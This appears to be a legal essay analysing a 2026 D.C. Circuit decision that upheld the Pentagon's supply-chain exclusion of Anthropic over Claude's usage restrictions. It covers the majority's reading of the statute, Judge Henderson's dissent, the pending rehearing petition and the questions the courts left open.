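On September 25 Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 statute. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny" its use, among other purposes. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the dictionary definitions the majority chose, which were "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" for "manipulate" and "to decline to grant or allow" for "deny".

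Under these definitions, Anthropic arranges Claude's behavior by training it, and declines to allow a use if that training makes Claude refuse the task. The majority did not doubt that the company meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to access a model after delivery did not help its case, because the Pentagon will need new versions and Anthropic trains each one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, adds that the court noted several occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked.

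Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the opinion. The majority agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of that advocacy. It held that the need for speed justified giving notice afterward, and that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had since argued its case to Hegseth and lost. It also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every contractor's use of Claude.

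Henderson thought the majority had taken "manipulate" out of context. The word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggested to her that Congress meant deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

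Henderson's reading seems to fit the law's purpose better than the majority's. A buyer who knows about a restriction can test for it, bargain over it or go elsewhere, but none of these works against a saboteur. The majority does have reasonable arguments from the text. The 2010 statute refers to "an adversary" and the 2018 one to "any person", and "maliciously" modifies only one item in the list. But Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested a narrower law.

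The majority's definition could also cover OpenAI, because a filter that blocks a lawful request is a skillful arrangement that does not allow a use. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk before it excluded OpenAI, but the ability to enforce a negotiated limit can now count against any vendor that has one.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the label under the 2010 statute | The exclusion under the 2018 statute |
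| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice only afterward | Unconstitutional | Lawful in the circumstances, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, and it did not review Trump's ban or the contractor boycott. One can consistently believe that the ban and the boycott were punishment and that the exclusion from Pentagon systems was a response to the contract dispute. The two accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, because Michael's memo was central to both cases.

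Neither result is final. The government appealed Lin's March order, and the appeals court for the western states paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, treated the request as still undecided on November 20. He thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

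The rehearing matters more than usual because only the D.C. Circuit hears these challenges. Its reading of the 2018 statute therefore applies to every federal contractor unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

### What the courts were not asked

Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose their own targets. They also did not decide what OpenAI's agreement allows, or whether the Pentagon is wise to demand "any lawful use" from every vendor. Lin's March decision, reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opened by describing "an important public debate" over the limits on surveillance and weapons, but the legal claims before her concerned how the government had treated a company that took one side.

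People who want courts to supply public reasoning still got much of it from these cases. Anyone can read Lin's 59 pages, Katsas's opinion and Henderson's reply to it. The evidence may be just as valuable, since without a lawsuit the public would probably never have seen Michael's memo or learned that, the day after the designation, he thought a deal was close. The courts were also fast. The D.C. Circuit ruled six and a half months after Anthropic filed its petition, far less time than the Ross case took.

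Outsiders also filed briefs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from 149 former judges, former military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Dean Ball, who fears that a bad court ruling could do lasting harm to AI, signed one too. All of these supported Anthropic, and the only brief listed as supporting the government is Thayer's. In a private negotiation, the Pentagon and a lab would probably not have asked so many people to comment on a contract clause.

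However, all this reasoning was about a narrower question than the one that divided the two sides. The majority in Washington left the larger question to the executive branch, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Fiss wanted judges to say what public values require, but the two judges in the majority declined to do so. They may well have been right about their role, since Congress has not told them what the military may do with AI.

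A different plaintiff might challenge the disputed uses directly but would have trouble getting a ruling. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. In 2010 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a father's suit to stop the government from killing his son, an American citizen in Yemen who died in a drone strike the next year. The judge ruled as he did partly because he considered the decision one for the political branches.
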